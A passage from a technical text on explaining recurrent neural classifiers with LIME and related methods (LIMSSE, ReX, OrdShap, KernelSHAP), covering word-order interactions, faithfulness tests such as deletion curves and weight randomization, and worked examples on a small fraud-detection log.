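### What a sum of separate effects leaves out

Liu and Zhang illustrate the problem with an LSTM that judges sentiment. It rates "He never fails in any exam." as positive and "He never attends any lecture, so he fails in any exam." as negative. They explained both predictions with Anchors, a method from LIME's inventors that looks for a few words whose presence is enough to determine the prediction. Anchors returned "never" and "fails" both times, even though "never" comes directly before "fails" only in the first sentence.

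LIME has the same limitation. A linear surrogate gives "fails" the same coefficient whether or not "never" is present, so, as with the enrollment and the transaction, it can't show that one word's effect depends on the other. Adding a product term for the two words would capture this dependence, but not whether their order matters, because "never" comes first in every masked copy that keeps both. No surrogate fitted to these copies, however complicated, can distinguish a classifier that needs "never" before "fails" from one that just needs both words. Distinguishing them requires copies with the words in a different order.

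LIME tends to pick out the right words. Mardaoui and Garreau showed that if a classifier's output is 1 only when all the words in a certain set are present, those words get large positive coefficients and the others get small ones. But each word's coefficient shrinks as the set grows. For a long text and a wide kernel, the formula from Lopardo and colleagues in the previous section gives each of p required words a coefficient of 6/((p + 1)(p + 2)). That is 1 for p = 1, 0.5 for p = 2, 0.3 for p = 3 and 0.14 for p = 5. If a five-word phrase affects the output only as a whole, its words can therefore rank below an unrelated word with a fifth of the phrase's effect.

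### LIMSSE: sampling short runs of words

Poerner and colleagues tried to solve the problem in 2018 by changing the copies. Their method, LIMSSE (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Substring-based Explanations), gives the classifier only a short run of consecutive words from the text. It picks a starting point and a length from one to six words at random, and repeats this 3,000 times per text. The mask has ones for the words in the run and zeros everywhere else. In a text of 150 words, each word appears in about 70 samples.

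The words in a LIMSSE sample keep their order and neighbours, so the network receives "not bad" as a phrase, with no gaps to fill or close up. However, the samples are very different from the original text. The default kernel of LIME's text explainer would give a six-word run from a 139-word text a weight below 0.01, whereas LIMSSE weights all samples equally. Its coefficients show how short pieces of the text affect the prediction by themselves, rather than how the prediction would change if they were removed from the text.

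Poerner and colleagues fitted the coefficients v in three ways. The simplest uses only the label the classifier chooses, and fits a logistic regression that predicts whether a sample Z gets class k. The other two use the strength of the classifier's response:

minimize Σ (z·v − p(k, Z))² or minimize Σ (z·v − s(k, Z))²

Here p is the probability of the class, and s is the raw class score from which the network computes that probability.

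### Hybrid documents and subject-verb agreement

To compare LIMSSE with other explainers, Poerner and colleagues needed texts in which they knew where the evidence was. They avoided relying on human judgment because people mark the evidence they would use themselves. For example, the surname "Kolstad" appears 13 times in their newsgroup data, 11 of them in posts about electronics. A classifier probably learns it as a sign of that topic, but the human annotator didn't mark it.

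The first test used hybrid documents, made by shuffling sentences from Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, or from newsgroup posts, and joining them ten at a time. If the classifier labeled a hybrid document positive, the explanation counted as correct when its top-ranked word came from a positive review. The classifiers included a bidirectional GRU and a bidirectional LSTM.

The second test used subject-verb agreement in English Wikipedia sentences. The network read everything before the verb and predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural. The GRU and the LSTM read from left to right and predicted correctly 99% of the time. An explanation counted as a hit when its top-ranked word was the verb's subject, which can be many words away from the verb.

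The table gives the share of hits. Omission deletes words, and occlusion replaces them with zeros. The seven-word versions remove each run of seven words that contains a given word and average the changes in the score. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score back through the network to the input words.

| Method | Yelp, GRU | Yelp, LSTM | Newsgroups, GRU | Newsgroups, LSTM | Agreement, GRU | Agreement, LSTM |
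|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMSSE, raw score | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| LIMSSE, probability | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| LIMSSE, label only | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Omission, one word | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Omission, seven words | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
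| Occlusion, one word | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Occlusion, seven words | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Random word | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Last word | – | – | – | – | 0.66 | 0.66 |

On hybrid documents, LIMSSE fitted to the raw score did slightly better than relevance propagation, although it needs no access to the network's internals. A random word scores about 0.7 on the Yelp test because there are only two classes, so high scores there are less impressive than they look. The newsgroup test has twenty classes and is harder to pass by luck. Fitting the surrogate to the label alone discards the strength of the evidence, and fitting it to a probability close to 1 hardly distinguishes a strong phrase from a very strong one. With two classes, an analyst who has only probabilities can convert them to log-odds to recover the difference between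 the raw scores.

On agreement, LIMSSE did about as well as always choosing the last word. Poerner and colleagues had expected it to fail, because a six-word sample can't contain a longer dependency. In one of their sentences, about "detailed information about the return of the christian religion", thirteen words separate the subject, "information", from the verb, so no sample contains both "information" and the end of the sentence. The network predicts a verb for each sample as if it were a complete sentence opening, so LIMSSE credits any singular noun for a singular prediction.

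This failure comes from the short samples, and other methods that alter the input don't fail this way. Occluding one word at a time matched relevance propagation on agreement, because it leaves the rest of the sentence in place. Deleting the word did worse, probably because it damages the syntax. The comparison did not include ordinary LIME. But with a placeholder and a narrow kernel, LIME's coefficients approach the effects of removing single words, so it should handle such sentences better than LIMSSE.

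Removing one word at a time misses evidence that other words duplicate, as happened with the LSTM on the newsgroup data. Wider windows raised the LSTM's newsgroup scores but lowered the agreement scores, because the evidence for agreement is often a single noun, which a seven-word window can't separate from its neighbours.

The tests also have limits. They check only the top-ranked word, and a positive review can contain neutral or negative sentences. In the agreement test, the subject is not always the only clue, since "few" also signals a plural. Hybrid documents also suit LIMSSE, because their ten unrelated sentences contain few long dependencies for it to miss.

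### How far back the classifier looks

Before choosing a window or merging old steps, it helps to know how much history the prediction depends on. Ozawa and Hagihara (2024), in *Extracting Explanatory Information from LSTM for Binary Classification of Time Series Data*, measured this on LSTMs that detect attacks in artificial network logs. They removed the recurrence, kept the trained weights, and compared each network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy between 0 and 1, with and without recurrence. The scores differed by at most 0.10 for the four networks that could recognize most attacks from a single row, and by 0.77 and 0.81 for the two that needed the pattern over time.

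For rows that only the LSTM classified correctly, Ozawa and Hagihara then fed it the current row plus one earlier row, then two, and so on, until the probability came within 0.05 of its value for the full log. This second test works on any classifier that accepts sequences of different lengths, and it takes at most one classifier call per sequence step. An analyst should continue a little past the stopping point, because a short history can produce the right probability by coincidence. If the last 20 events of a 139-event log reproduce the score and adding earlier events doesn't change it, LIME can treat the first 119 as one unit. If the score keeps changing until the first event is included, a short window will give a misleading explanation.

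### Tests with planted rules

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested LIME on a recurrent classifier. They planted artificial rules in three text datasets and trained a bidirectional LSTM on each. In the simplest rule, one special token determined the label. In the "token in context" rule, that token determined the label only if another special token was also present. In the "ordered pair" rule, the label was class 0 if two tokens appeared in one order and class 1 if they appeared in the reverse order.

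The LSTMs scored at least 99.8% on texts whose labels followed the rule, while LSTMs trained without the planted texts scored 50%. The trained networks therefore relied on the special tokens. For the two-token rules, Bastings and colleagues also put single special tokens into ordinary training texts, so a copy that lacked one of the pair still resembled the training data.

The table shows how well LIME did with 3,000 copies and a placeholder for unknown words. The main figure is the share of the rule's tokens that LIME ranked first, for a single token, or in the top two, for a pair. The number in brackets is the average rank by which all of the rule's tokens have appeared.

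| Planted rule | Film sentences | Full film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) | 1.00 (1) |
| Token in context | 0.84 (6) | 0.66 (82) | 0.85 (8) |
| Ordered pair | 0.85 (4) | 0.80 (40) | 0.66 (33) |

LIME found single tokens every time, but it often missed one of a pair, especially in the reviews, which are about ten times as long as the sentences. More copies helped only up to a point. For ordered pairs in reviews, the share rose from 0.62 with 100 copies to 0.78 with 1,000 and 0.80 with 3,000. A likely reason is that when LIME removes one of the two tokens, the rule no longer applies and the network relies on the review's ordinary words. Those words then influence the score in many copies, so LIME attributes part of the score to them.

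Bastings and colleagues concluded that deleting words works worse on average than replacing them, but that average includes BERT, a transformer. For the LSTM with 3,000 copies, the two methods scored nearly the same, about 0.85, across the nine combinations of rule and dataset.

Even when LIME ranks both tokens of an ordered pair highest, its explanation doesn't show how their order determines the class. The same two tokens rank highest for class 0 and class 1, just as "never" and "fails" explain both a positive and a negative sentence.

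In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of small LSTMs by hand instead of training them. One task was to detect whether certain letters appear in a certain order, such as an "a" anywhere before a "b". All five explainers tested, including occlusion, gave some wrong explanations. In the input "aacb", the output depends on the two a's and the b. Occluding either "a" doesn't change the output because the other remains, so occlusion gives importance only to the "b".

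LIME was not among the five, but if each replacement is neutral and every mask has equal weight, its coefficients would be 0.25 for each "a", 0 for the "c" and 0.75 for the "b". With a wide kernel, LIME therefore identifies both "a"s and the "b" here, although it still can't show that an "a" has to come first.

### Adding order and position to the explanation

To test whether order matters in the three-event log, an analyst can add one copy with the enrollment and the transaction exchanged. The score falls from 0.80 to 0.30 if the classifier depends on the enrollment coming first, and stays at 0.80 if it depends only on both events being present. The exchange also changes how far both events are from the end, which can by itself affect a real recurrent network's score. Moving the login to the front is a control for this, because it shifts the enrollment but keeps it before the transaction.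 The exchanged log must also be plausible, or it becomes an off-distribution input.

ReX, the framework of Liu and Zhang, builds such checks into LIME and Anchors. It adds two kinds of conditions to the usual ones about presence:

- A position condition concerns one word, such as "only" appearing at the second position or later.
- An order condition concerns two words and the distance between them, such as "fails" coming exactly one position after "never".

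The way the copies are made has to change too, or these conditions would never vary independently of which steps are present. ReX replaces words with others that a language model predicts could appear in the context, deletes some, and then swaps two of the remaining words. Liu and Zhang swapped only neighbouring words in an earlier version, and they decided against shuffling whole texts because it is hard to fit a simple explanation to so many different inputs.

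With these changes, Anchors separates the two sentences about exams. The rule for the positive one requires "fails" directly after "never", and the rule for the negative one requires the two words to be at least two positions apart. For "Bob is not a bad boy", the LIME version of ReX gives a weight of 0.45 to "not" coming before "bad" and negative weights to the two words. ReX also works on measurements. When a recurrent network marked reading 428 of a heart recording as abnormal, ordinary Anchors listed eight earlier readings, while ReX listed two, 413 and 425, with at least three readings between them.

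Liu and Zhang tested ReX on the heart-recording network, an LSTM for sentiment and several transformers. They measured how often the surrogate correctly predicted the classifier's output on altered inputs. For the LSTM, this accuracy rose from 58% with ordinary LIME to 75% with ReX. For the heart-recording network, it rose from 62% to 80%, though on only nine abnormal recordings. ReX also increased the share of altered inputs to which Anchors' rules applied for the LSTM, from 1.9% to 10.8%, with about the same precision.

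These gains partly reflect the choice of test inputs. According to the earlier version of the paper, ReX's own procedure generated those inputs, with deletions and swaps, so ordinary LIME had to predict the effect of changes it had never sampled. The test is fair for someone who wants to know how the classifier treats reordered texts, but it doesn't show that ordinary LIME is equally poor at predicting what happens when words are only masked.

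ReX also helped people predict the LSTM's output. Nineteen computer science students saw five sentences with their explanations, then tried to predict the output for ten new variants of each sentence. With ordinary Anchors, they made a prediction 44% of the time and were right in 48% of those cases. With ReX, they made a prediction 69% of the time and were right in 87% of those cases. Some of the difference arose because students often applied the rules from ordinary Anchors to sentences of a different length, where those rules don't hold. The study didn't include LIME, whose weighted conditions may be harder to apply than a rule.

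The main drawback of ReX for LIME is the number of conditions. Even with distances limited to five words in the sentiment tests, Liu and Zhang's definitions allow about 5,600 conditions for a 20-word sentence, many of them equivalent. Explaining one LSTM prediction took 4.0 seconds instead of 0.15, which is still quick. Because so many conditions are similar, repeated runs may select different ones, which makes the stability check from the previous section especially important. The five-word limit also excludes more distant pairs, such as "never" and "fails" in the sentence about lectures, which are six words apart.

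Fewer terms are enough to show only whether a step's position matters. *OrdShap* (Hill et al., 2025) shuffles the steps as well as removing some, and fits two coefficients per step, so a 139-event log needs 278. One coefficient measures the step's effect averaged over all positions, and the other measures how that effect changes as the step moves later.

In one example, a hat is worth 3 if it comes after a bag, and nothing otherwise. In the sequence hat, hat, hat, bag, right glove, right glove, no hat comes after the bag, and the gloves don't make a pair. Every masked copy is therefore worth zero, so SHAP and LIME would both give every item a score of zero. Shuffling the sequence shows that the hats and the bag would count in another order.

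On hospital records, the method showed that a bedside glucose test affected the prediction mainly through its timing. The model was more likely to predict a stay of three days or more when the test came late. On film reviews, sentence order hardly affected the prediction. All the models in these real-data experiments were transformers. The method also averages over random orders, most of which could never occur in a real hospital stay, so the results describe a step's general effect more than its role in a particular record.

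### Interaction terms and their cost

When order is not in question, ordinary masks can show which units depend on each other. The surrogate then needs a term for each pair:

g(z) = b + Σ a_i·z_i + Σ c_ij·z_i·z_j

For the three-event log, this recovers the classifier's formula exactly, with 0.5 for the pair of enrollment and transaction and zero for each event alone. If either event were enough, each would get 0.5 and the pair −0.5. A positive pair term thus means that the effect depends on both units being present, while a negative one means that the two units provide the same evidence.

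The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units, as the table shows.

| Units | All pairs | Pairs at most five steps apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 35 |
| 20 | 190 | 85 |
| 139 | 9,591 | 680 |
| 260 | 33,670 | 1,285 |

The usual 5,000 copies can't determine 9,591 pair terms without further assumptions. The computation per copy also grows with the square of the number of coefficients, so the regression for 139 events takes nearly 5,000 times as much per copy as the ordinary surrogate. Limiting the distance between paired events reduces the number of terms but rules out the distant dependencies that recurrent networks can learn. Grouping the log into about 20 units keeps every pair of units and needs only about 190 terms.

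The four-copy check described earlier for "never" and "write" also measures the interaction of two units, without a regression:

score with both − score without i − score without j + score without either

For the enrollment and the transaction, this is 0.80 − 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.50. Checking all pairs among the ten top-ranked units takes 56 calls to the classifier. The top ten can omit a unit that raises the score next to one event and lowers it next to another, because that unit's ordinary coefficient may be close to zero.

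In *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, Jumelet and Zuidema (2023) tested several ways of measuring interactions on small LSTMs. They trained the networks to perfect accuracy on artificial languages, one of which required the first two symbols to be identical, and checked whether each method ranked the symbols that actually depended on each other highest. Some methods recovered the rules, but only with certain replacements for the removed symbols. The results on artificial languages didn't reliably predict which methods worked on a large language model.

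Group ablation, one of the tested methods, removes two units together and records the total drop in the score. That total includes the units' separate effects, so two events that independently add 0.2 and 0.3 would get 0.5, the same as the enrollment and the transaction, even though they don't interact. The four-score formula gives zero for the independent events.

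## Testing whether the explanation is faithful to the classifier

An explanation can be stable from run to run and look sensible to an expert, yet describe the classifier badly. The hybrid-document and agreement tests compare explainers in general, but an analyst also has to check the individual explanation. It makes sense to start with the check that needs only extra classifier calls and leave those that need a new or altered network until last.

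### How well the surrogate fits fresh masks

LIME returns a weighted R² with every explanation:

R² = 1 − Σ π_i (f_i − g_i)² / Σ π_i (f_i − f̄)²

Here f_i is the classifier's score for copy i, g_i is the surrogate's, π_i is the copy's weight and f̄ is the weighted mean score. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of this kind and using it to choose between types of surrogate, such as linear models and trees.

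The software computes R² on the same copies it used to fit the surrogate, which inflates R² when the surrogate has many coefficients. With 1,000 copies and 600 coefficients, R² would reach about 0.6 even if the scores were random numbers. To correct this, one can draw perhaps a thousand new masks, score them, and compute R² on them without refitting the coefficients.

In the three-event log, R² is 0.73 when all eight masks have equal weight. The variance of the classifier's scores is 0.0569, and the surrogate, with coefficients of 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25, accounts for 0.0413 of it. The remaining 0.0156 comes from the interaction between the enrollment and the transaction. The surrogate is 0.125 too low when both are on or both are off and 0.125 too high when only one is on, an error that more copies would not reduce.

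R² also depends on the kernel width. At the default width, it was 0.84 for the same log. At a very narrow width, it approaches 1 for almost any classifier, because a linear surrogate can always match the intact input and the copies that lack one unit. R² values are therefore comparable only at the same width. The typical error, here 0.125 in units of the score, is often easier to judge than R², especially if the scores hardly vary.

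A surrogate that fits masked inputs perfectly may still reveal little about how the classifier treats real ones. Suppose a fraud classifier was trained on logs without the filler event, and each filler lowers its score by 0.005. A surrogate that gives every event a coefficient of 0.005 then has an R² of 1. Real logs contain no fillers, so these coefficients don't show how the classifier distinguishes stolen accounts from honest ones. Testing the surrogate on new masks can't reveal the problem, because they use the same filler.

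A better check is to run the classifier on a few realistic variants of the log, for instance one with an ordinary login in place of the enrollment. The surrogate can't predict these scores exactly, since its inputs only encode whether each step is "on" or "off". But if the surrogate puts most of the weight on the enrollment and no realistic substitute changes the classifier's score, the coefficient probably reflects the filler.

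### Deletion and insertion curves

R² measures how closely the surrogate's predictions match the classifier's, while deletion and insertion curves test the ranking of the units. A deletion curve starts with the intact sequence and replaces units one at a time, from the top-ranked down, recording the class probability after each step. An insertion curve starts with every unit replaced and restores the originals in the same order. If the ranking is good, the probability should fall quickly during deletion and rise quickly during insertion.

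AUC Difference, one of the two tests that Papadeas and colleagues used, combines the curves:

AUC Difference = ∫ I(p) dp − ∫ D(p) dp

D(p) is the probability after replacing the top-ranked fraction p of the steps, and I(p) is the probability after restoring that fraction. Both integrals run from 0 to 1. The replacement values come from the "opposite class", which is found by averaging the training series of each class and picking the average to which the classifier gives the lowest probability of belonging to the predicted class.

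The table applies the test to the three-event log, replacing events with LIME's filler and joining the points with straight lines. LIME gave the enrollment and the transaction equal coefficients and the login a smaller one, so the first row shows its ranking.

| Order | Deletion | Area | Insertion | Area | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| enrollment, transaction, login | 0.80, 0.30, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.350 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.383 | 0.033 |
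| enrollment, login, transaction | 0.80, 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.283 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.283 | 0 |
| login, enrollment, transaction | 0.80, 0.60, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.383 | 0.10, 0.30, 0.30, 0.80 | 0.350 | −0.033 |

The area under the first deletion curve is the average of its three strips, (0.55 + 0.30 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.350. LIME's order has the best difference, but the second order has a better deletion curve. Once the enrollment is gone, removing the transaction doesn't lower the score any further, so the deletion test alone favors an order that removes the login next. The insertion test corrects this because the score doesn't rise until both the enrollment and the transaction are present.

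The best possible difference for this log is only 0.033, although the theoretical maximum is 1. A low difference can therefore come from the classifier rather than the explanation. Random step orders are a useful baseline because their average difference is exactly zero for any classifier. Deleting some steps at random leaves the same kind of mixture of present and deleted steps as inserting the others at random.

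InterpretTime is a library and testing method from Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*. It measures the relative drop in the class probability S when a corrupted series X̄ takes the place of the original X:

S̃ = (S(X) − S(X̄)) / S(X)

The test replaces readings with normally distributed noise, once from the highest attribution down and once from the lowest up. The areas under the two curves of S̃, A_top and A_bottom, show how well the explainer found the most and the least important readings. A second score combines them:

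F = A_top · (1 − A_bottom) / (A_top + 1 − A_bottom)

F is a harmonic mean without the usual factor of 2, so its maximum is 0.5. For the three-event log, using LIME's filler instead of noise, A_top is 0.56, A_bottom is 0.52 and F is 0.26.

InterpretTime does not alter readings with negative attributions, whereas AUC Difference ranks events by the absolute size of their attributions. AUC Difference may therefore start by deleting events that strongly oppose the predicted class. Deleting them raises the score for that class, which counts against the explanation even though it was right. With LIME, ranking by signed coefficients is safer.

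### Why these tests can favour LIME

LIME ranks units by how far the score falls when a filler replaces them, and a deletion test with the same filler measures nearly the same thing. Suppose a linear classifier multiplies a patient's temperature by 0.01 and a blood value by 0.05. The temperature is 38.5 against an average of 37, and the blood value is 4 against an average of 1. Replacing the temperature with zero lowers the score by 0.385, and replacing the blood value with zero lowers it by 0.20, so the temperature ranks first. If averages are the fillers, the drops are 0.015 and 0.15, and the blood value ranks first. Each ranking passes a deletion test with its own filler and fails one with the other filler, so the test can't show which filler to use.

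The same bias may have affected the selectivity scores of Solís-Martín and colleagues, and Papadeas and colleagues saw similar effects with SHAP. For one classifier of weight-lifting movements, explanations made with zeros did better under two of InterpretTime's four kinds of replacement, and those made with averages did better under the other two. Explanations made with averages scored better on AUC Difference throughout.

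Arras and colleagues accounted for the circularity in a deletion test on a bidirectional LSTM for sentiment. They removed up to three words from each of 1,849 sentences and measured the loss of accuracy on a scale where random removal scored 0. They assigned 100 to occlusion with zeros because it works almost like the test. Relevance propagation scored 97. Because it doesn't alter the input, that score is stronger evidence for it than the 100 is for occlusion. When they instead removed the words with the lowest relevance from misclassified sentences to see whether accuracy recovered, relevance propagation scored only 49.

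For LIME, at least one test should replace the removed units with something that was not used to produce the explanation. Comparing LIME's ranking with the one obtained by removing each unit alone is also worthwhile. If LIME's ranking does no better, the thousands of masked copies have added little to it.

Off-distribution inputs affect the test as much as the explanation, and changing the filler doesn't solve the problem. Turbé and colleagues dealt with it by replacing up to 80% of the readings in each training batch with noise, in blocks of about one to seven steps, so that the test inputs resembled the training inputs. This works only if the analyst plans the test before training. A classifier already in use would need retraining, and the new network might rely on different evidence.

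Papadeas and colleagues skipped the noisy training because it made their non-neural classifiers less accurate. They suspect that skipping it is why their InterpretTime results varied so much with the choice of replacement. In one case, accuracy fell slightly and then rose again as they replaced more readings.

### Scores that differ by class

Averaging results over a test set can hide the fact that a faithfulness test works for only one class. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) examined this problem in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, using two convolutional networks, four datasets and five explainers. Their degradation score is the average gap between two curves, one produced by replacing the least important readings first and the other by replacing the most important first. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better.

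They then subtracted a penalty, which for two classes is half the difference between the classes' average scores. On recordings from a car subsystem, with zeros replacing the readings, occlusion had a degradation score of 0.205 for one of the networks before the penalty and −0.001 after it. The explanations for one class must therefore have scored about 0.41 on average, and those for the other about zero. The replacements with the best overall scores often had the largest gaps between classes.

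Baer and colleagues think the cause is that classifiers associate certain replacement values with one class. The three-event fraud classifier gives a log of fillers a fraud score of 0.10, which is a 90% probability of being honest. If an honest account starts at 95%, replacing every event lowers that probability only to 90%, so the deletion test has almost no drop to measure. A poor score for honest accounts would then be due to the filler rather than the explanations.

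The analyst can anticipate this problem by checking the score with every unit off, which they should already have. AUC Difference reduces the problem by taking its fillers from the opposite class, though a class average may not resemble any real series. Reporting results for each predicted class also helps. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) recommends plotting the distribution of score drops across samples, since an average can also hide explanations that fail on individual inputs.

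In a follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) compared the degradation score with how well the attributions picked out steps where they had planted a signal. They made eight datasets of noisy 150-step series, placing a level shift, pulse, wave or trend at a random position in each series. Both classes contained the same kind of signal, but in class 1 it was twice as strong or twice as long.

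The explanations were better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets by that measure, but better for class 0 in six by the degradation score. The rank correlation between the two measures, calculated for each dataset and class, ranged only from −0.18 to 0.29.

The degradation score may still be right, because a network may not use the whole planted signal. It may need only the edges to detect a level shift, and an explanation that marks only the edges would then be faithful but score badly against the planted window. Baer and colleagues acknowledge this, but their results still show that a good deletion score doesn't prove the explainer found the signal. Neither study included LIME or a recurrent classifier.

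### Cases with a known answer

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on logistic regressions and decision trees, trained on book and DVD reviews so that no prediction used more than ten words. LIME selected ten words for each prediction, using 15,000 altered copies of each review, and recovered over 90% of the important features. A method that removed words one at a time did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often has no effect.

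The test measured recall, the share of the words the classifier relied on that appeared in LIME's ten-word explanation. It did not measure how many of the ten words were irrelevant, so if a prediction depended on four words, LIME could select all four along with six irrelevant ones and still score 100%.

Arras and colleagues built a test specifically for LSTMs. Each step of the input has two slots. Most steps have a random number in the second slot and zero in the first, but two steps have their number in the first slot instead. The network has to add those two numbers, or subtract the later one from the earlier, and ignore the others. An LSTM with a single hidden unit can do this almost perfectly, so a good explanation should give all the relevance to those two steps.

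For each task, 50 LSTMs were trained and then tested on sequences of 13 or 14 steps. The table shows the average share of relevance that fell on the two correct steps. An explainer that spread relevance evenly across all steps would score about 15%.

| Method | Addition | Subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation (best version) | 99.95% | 99.3% |
| Gradient times input | 99.7% | 98.3% |
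| Occlusion with zeros | 99.8% | 25.4% |

Subtraction, unlike addition, depends on order, so the network has to keep track of which number came first. Arras and colleagues suspect that occlusion fails on subtraction because the LSTM was trained only on inputs with two relevant numbers, so its output becomes unreliable when one is missing.

They left LIME out because they considered only methods without sampling. But LIME with zeros and a narrow kernel approaches occlusion, so it would probably fail on subtraction too. A wider kernel adds copies with even more missing numbers. The networks are tiny, so anyone can check this and test whether the zeros are the cause. All the numbers in the subtraction task lie between 0.5 and 1, so one can replace a number with 0.75 in the same slot instead of with zero. Every copy then still has two relevant numbers. If LIME finds the right steps with this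 replacement but not with zeros, the zeros caused the failure.

Turbé and colleagues used series with six channels of 500 steps and planted a short wave in two randomly chosen channels of each. The class depended on whether the sum of the two waves' frequencies reached a threshold. Their classifiers included a bidirectional LSTM, but LIME was not among the six explainers. The closest to LIME was KernelSHAP, which also fits a weighted linear surrogate to masked copies of the input but weights the copies differently.

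For the LSTM, KernelSHAP had an A_top of 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.30 for random attributions. Shapley value sampling, a slower method, reached 0.55. KernelSHAP probably did poorly because it had so many units, with 3,000 readings in each series, so the result doesn't show how LIME would do with 20 segments.

| Test | Recurrent classifier | LIME included |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-word models (Ribeiro and colleagues) | no | yes |
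| Addition and subtraction (Arras and colleagues) | LSTM | no |
| Planted waves (Turbé and colleagues) | bidirectional LSTM | no, but KernelSHAP was |
| Planted shifts, pulses, waves and trends (Baer and colleagues) | no | no |
| Planted words (Bastings and colleagues) | bidirectional LSTM | yes |

The planted-word test described in the previous section is the only one that applied standard LIME to a recurrent classifier. Analysts working with event logs or sensor data have to run their own test. They can add a known signal to some of the training sequences, train a second classifier, and confirm that it relies on the signal. They can then run LIME on this classifier with the same units, replacement and kernel width they use for the real one. If LIME identifies the signal, these settings can find a signal of that kind, though the real classifier may use something more complicated.

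### Randomizing the classifier's weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation. It replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and repeats the explanation. If the explanation stays the same, it can't depend on what the network learned. The test can randomize all the weights at once, layer by layer in a cascade, or in a single layer. A related test, which *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes, compares the original network with one trained on shuffled labels.

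Some methods that produce attractive pictures from a network's gradients fail these tests. LIME is unlikely to fail outright, because it fits its coefficients to the classifier's scores. The tests are also easy to pass. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every explainer in the comparison passed when all the weights were random.

With LIME, the test is most useful for finding coding mistakes, such as using stored scores from an earlier model, and patterns that don't come from training. For example, in a recurrent network with one hidden number and a random recurrent weight of 0.5, each later step at least halves the influence of an earlier one. LIME would therefore give the last few events nearly all the attribution, even though the network is untrained. If the trained network's explanation also favours the last events, it may be faithful, but it isn't evidence that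 the network learned to rely on them. Large peaks can also get high attribution without training, because replacing a peak with zeros changes almost any network's output more than replacing a flat stretch does.

The comparison should use the same masks for the trained and random networks, and repeat the test with about ten sets of random weights. The rank correlation between the trained and random networks' attributions should be far below the correlation between two LIME runs on the trained network. The comparison should also include the sizes of the coefficients, because a random network may give nearly the same score to every masked copy of the input, which makes its coefficients tiny and their order meaningless.

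*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome also depends on the data and the task. It used images containing both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognize the digit and another to recognize the shape. A method that had failed the original test passed this one. To adapt the test to sequences, one could train two classifiers on the same logs, one to detect fraud and the other to predict, say, the type of client. The explanations of their predictions for the same log should differ. This test is more demanding than a comparison with random weights.

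### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| R² is high on the fitted copies but low on fresh ones | too few copies for the number of units | more copies or fewer units |
| R² is low on both | units interact, or the replacement is random | the four-score check on top pairs; a fixed replacement |
| R² is high, but realistic variants of the input contradict the coefficients | the classifier reacts to the filler | another replacement |
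| The deletion curve is good only with LIME's own filler | the test and the explanation share a replacement | report results for both fillers |
| The deletion curve is flat for one predicted class | the filler looks like that class | fillers from the opposite class |
| The deletion curve falls late, after several top units are gone | the units duplicate each other's evidence | remove them as a group; a wider kernel |
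| Deletion works at once, but insertion works only after several units | the units matter only in combination | pair terms or a single unit for the group |
| LIME misses a planted signal that the classifier uses | unsuitable units, filler or kernel width | change one setting at a time |
| The explanation survives random weights | a coding error, or a pattern from the input, filler or architecture | check for stored scores; compare two classifiers trained for different tasks |

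## Choosing between LIME and other explainers for recurrent models

LIME needs only the classifier's scores, so it works on almost any model. But its coefficients depend on a kernel chosen by rule of thumb, and they don't have to sum to any particular value. Other explainers offer stronger guarantees or require less computation, but several need access to the network's gradients or weights.

### KernelSHAP: the same regression with different weights

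Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, showed that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if its weights are changed and its complexity penalty is dropped. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. To find an event's Shapley value, one starts with a log of fillers and replaces them with the real events one at a time, each in its own place. The value is the average change in the score when that event is added, taken over every possible order.

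KernelSHAP, the method built on this result, gives a mask the weight

π(z) = (M − 1) / (C(M, k) · k · (M − k))

where M is the number of units, k is the number the mask keeps, and C(M, k) is the number of masks that keep k units. The weight is infinite for the full and the empty mask, so KernelSHAP forces the surrogate to match the classifier exactly on both.

In the three-event log, the formula gives 2/(3·1·2) = 1/3 for a mask that keeps one event and 2/(3·2·1) = 1/3 for a mask that keeps two, so all six partial logs count equally. The intercept has to be 0.10, the score of the empty log, and the attributions have to add up to 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70. If the enrollment and the transaction each get a, the login gets 0.70 − 2a, and the squared error over the six partial logs is

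2(a − 0.5)² + 2(2a − 0.5)² + 2a²

This is smallest at a = 0.25, so the attributions are 0.25 for the enrollment, 0.20 for the login and 0.25 for the transaction. Averaging over orders gives the same answer, because the enrollment adds 0.5 in the half of the orders where the transaction is already on, and nothing in the other half.

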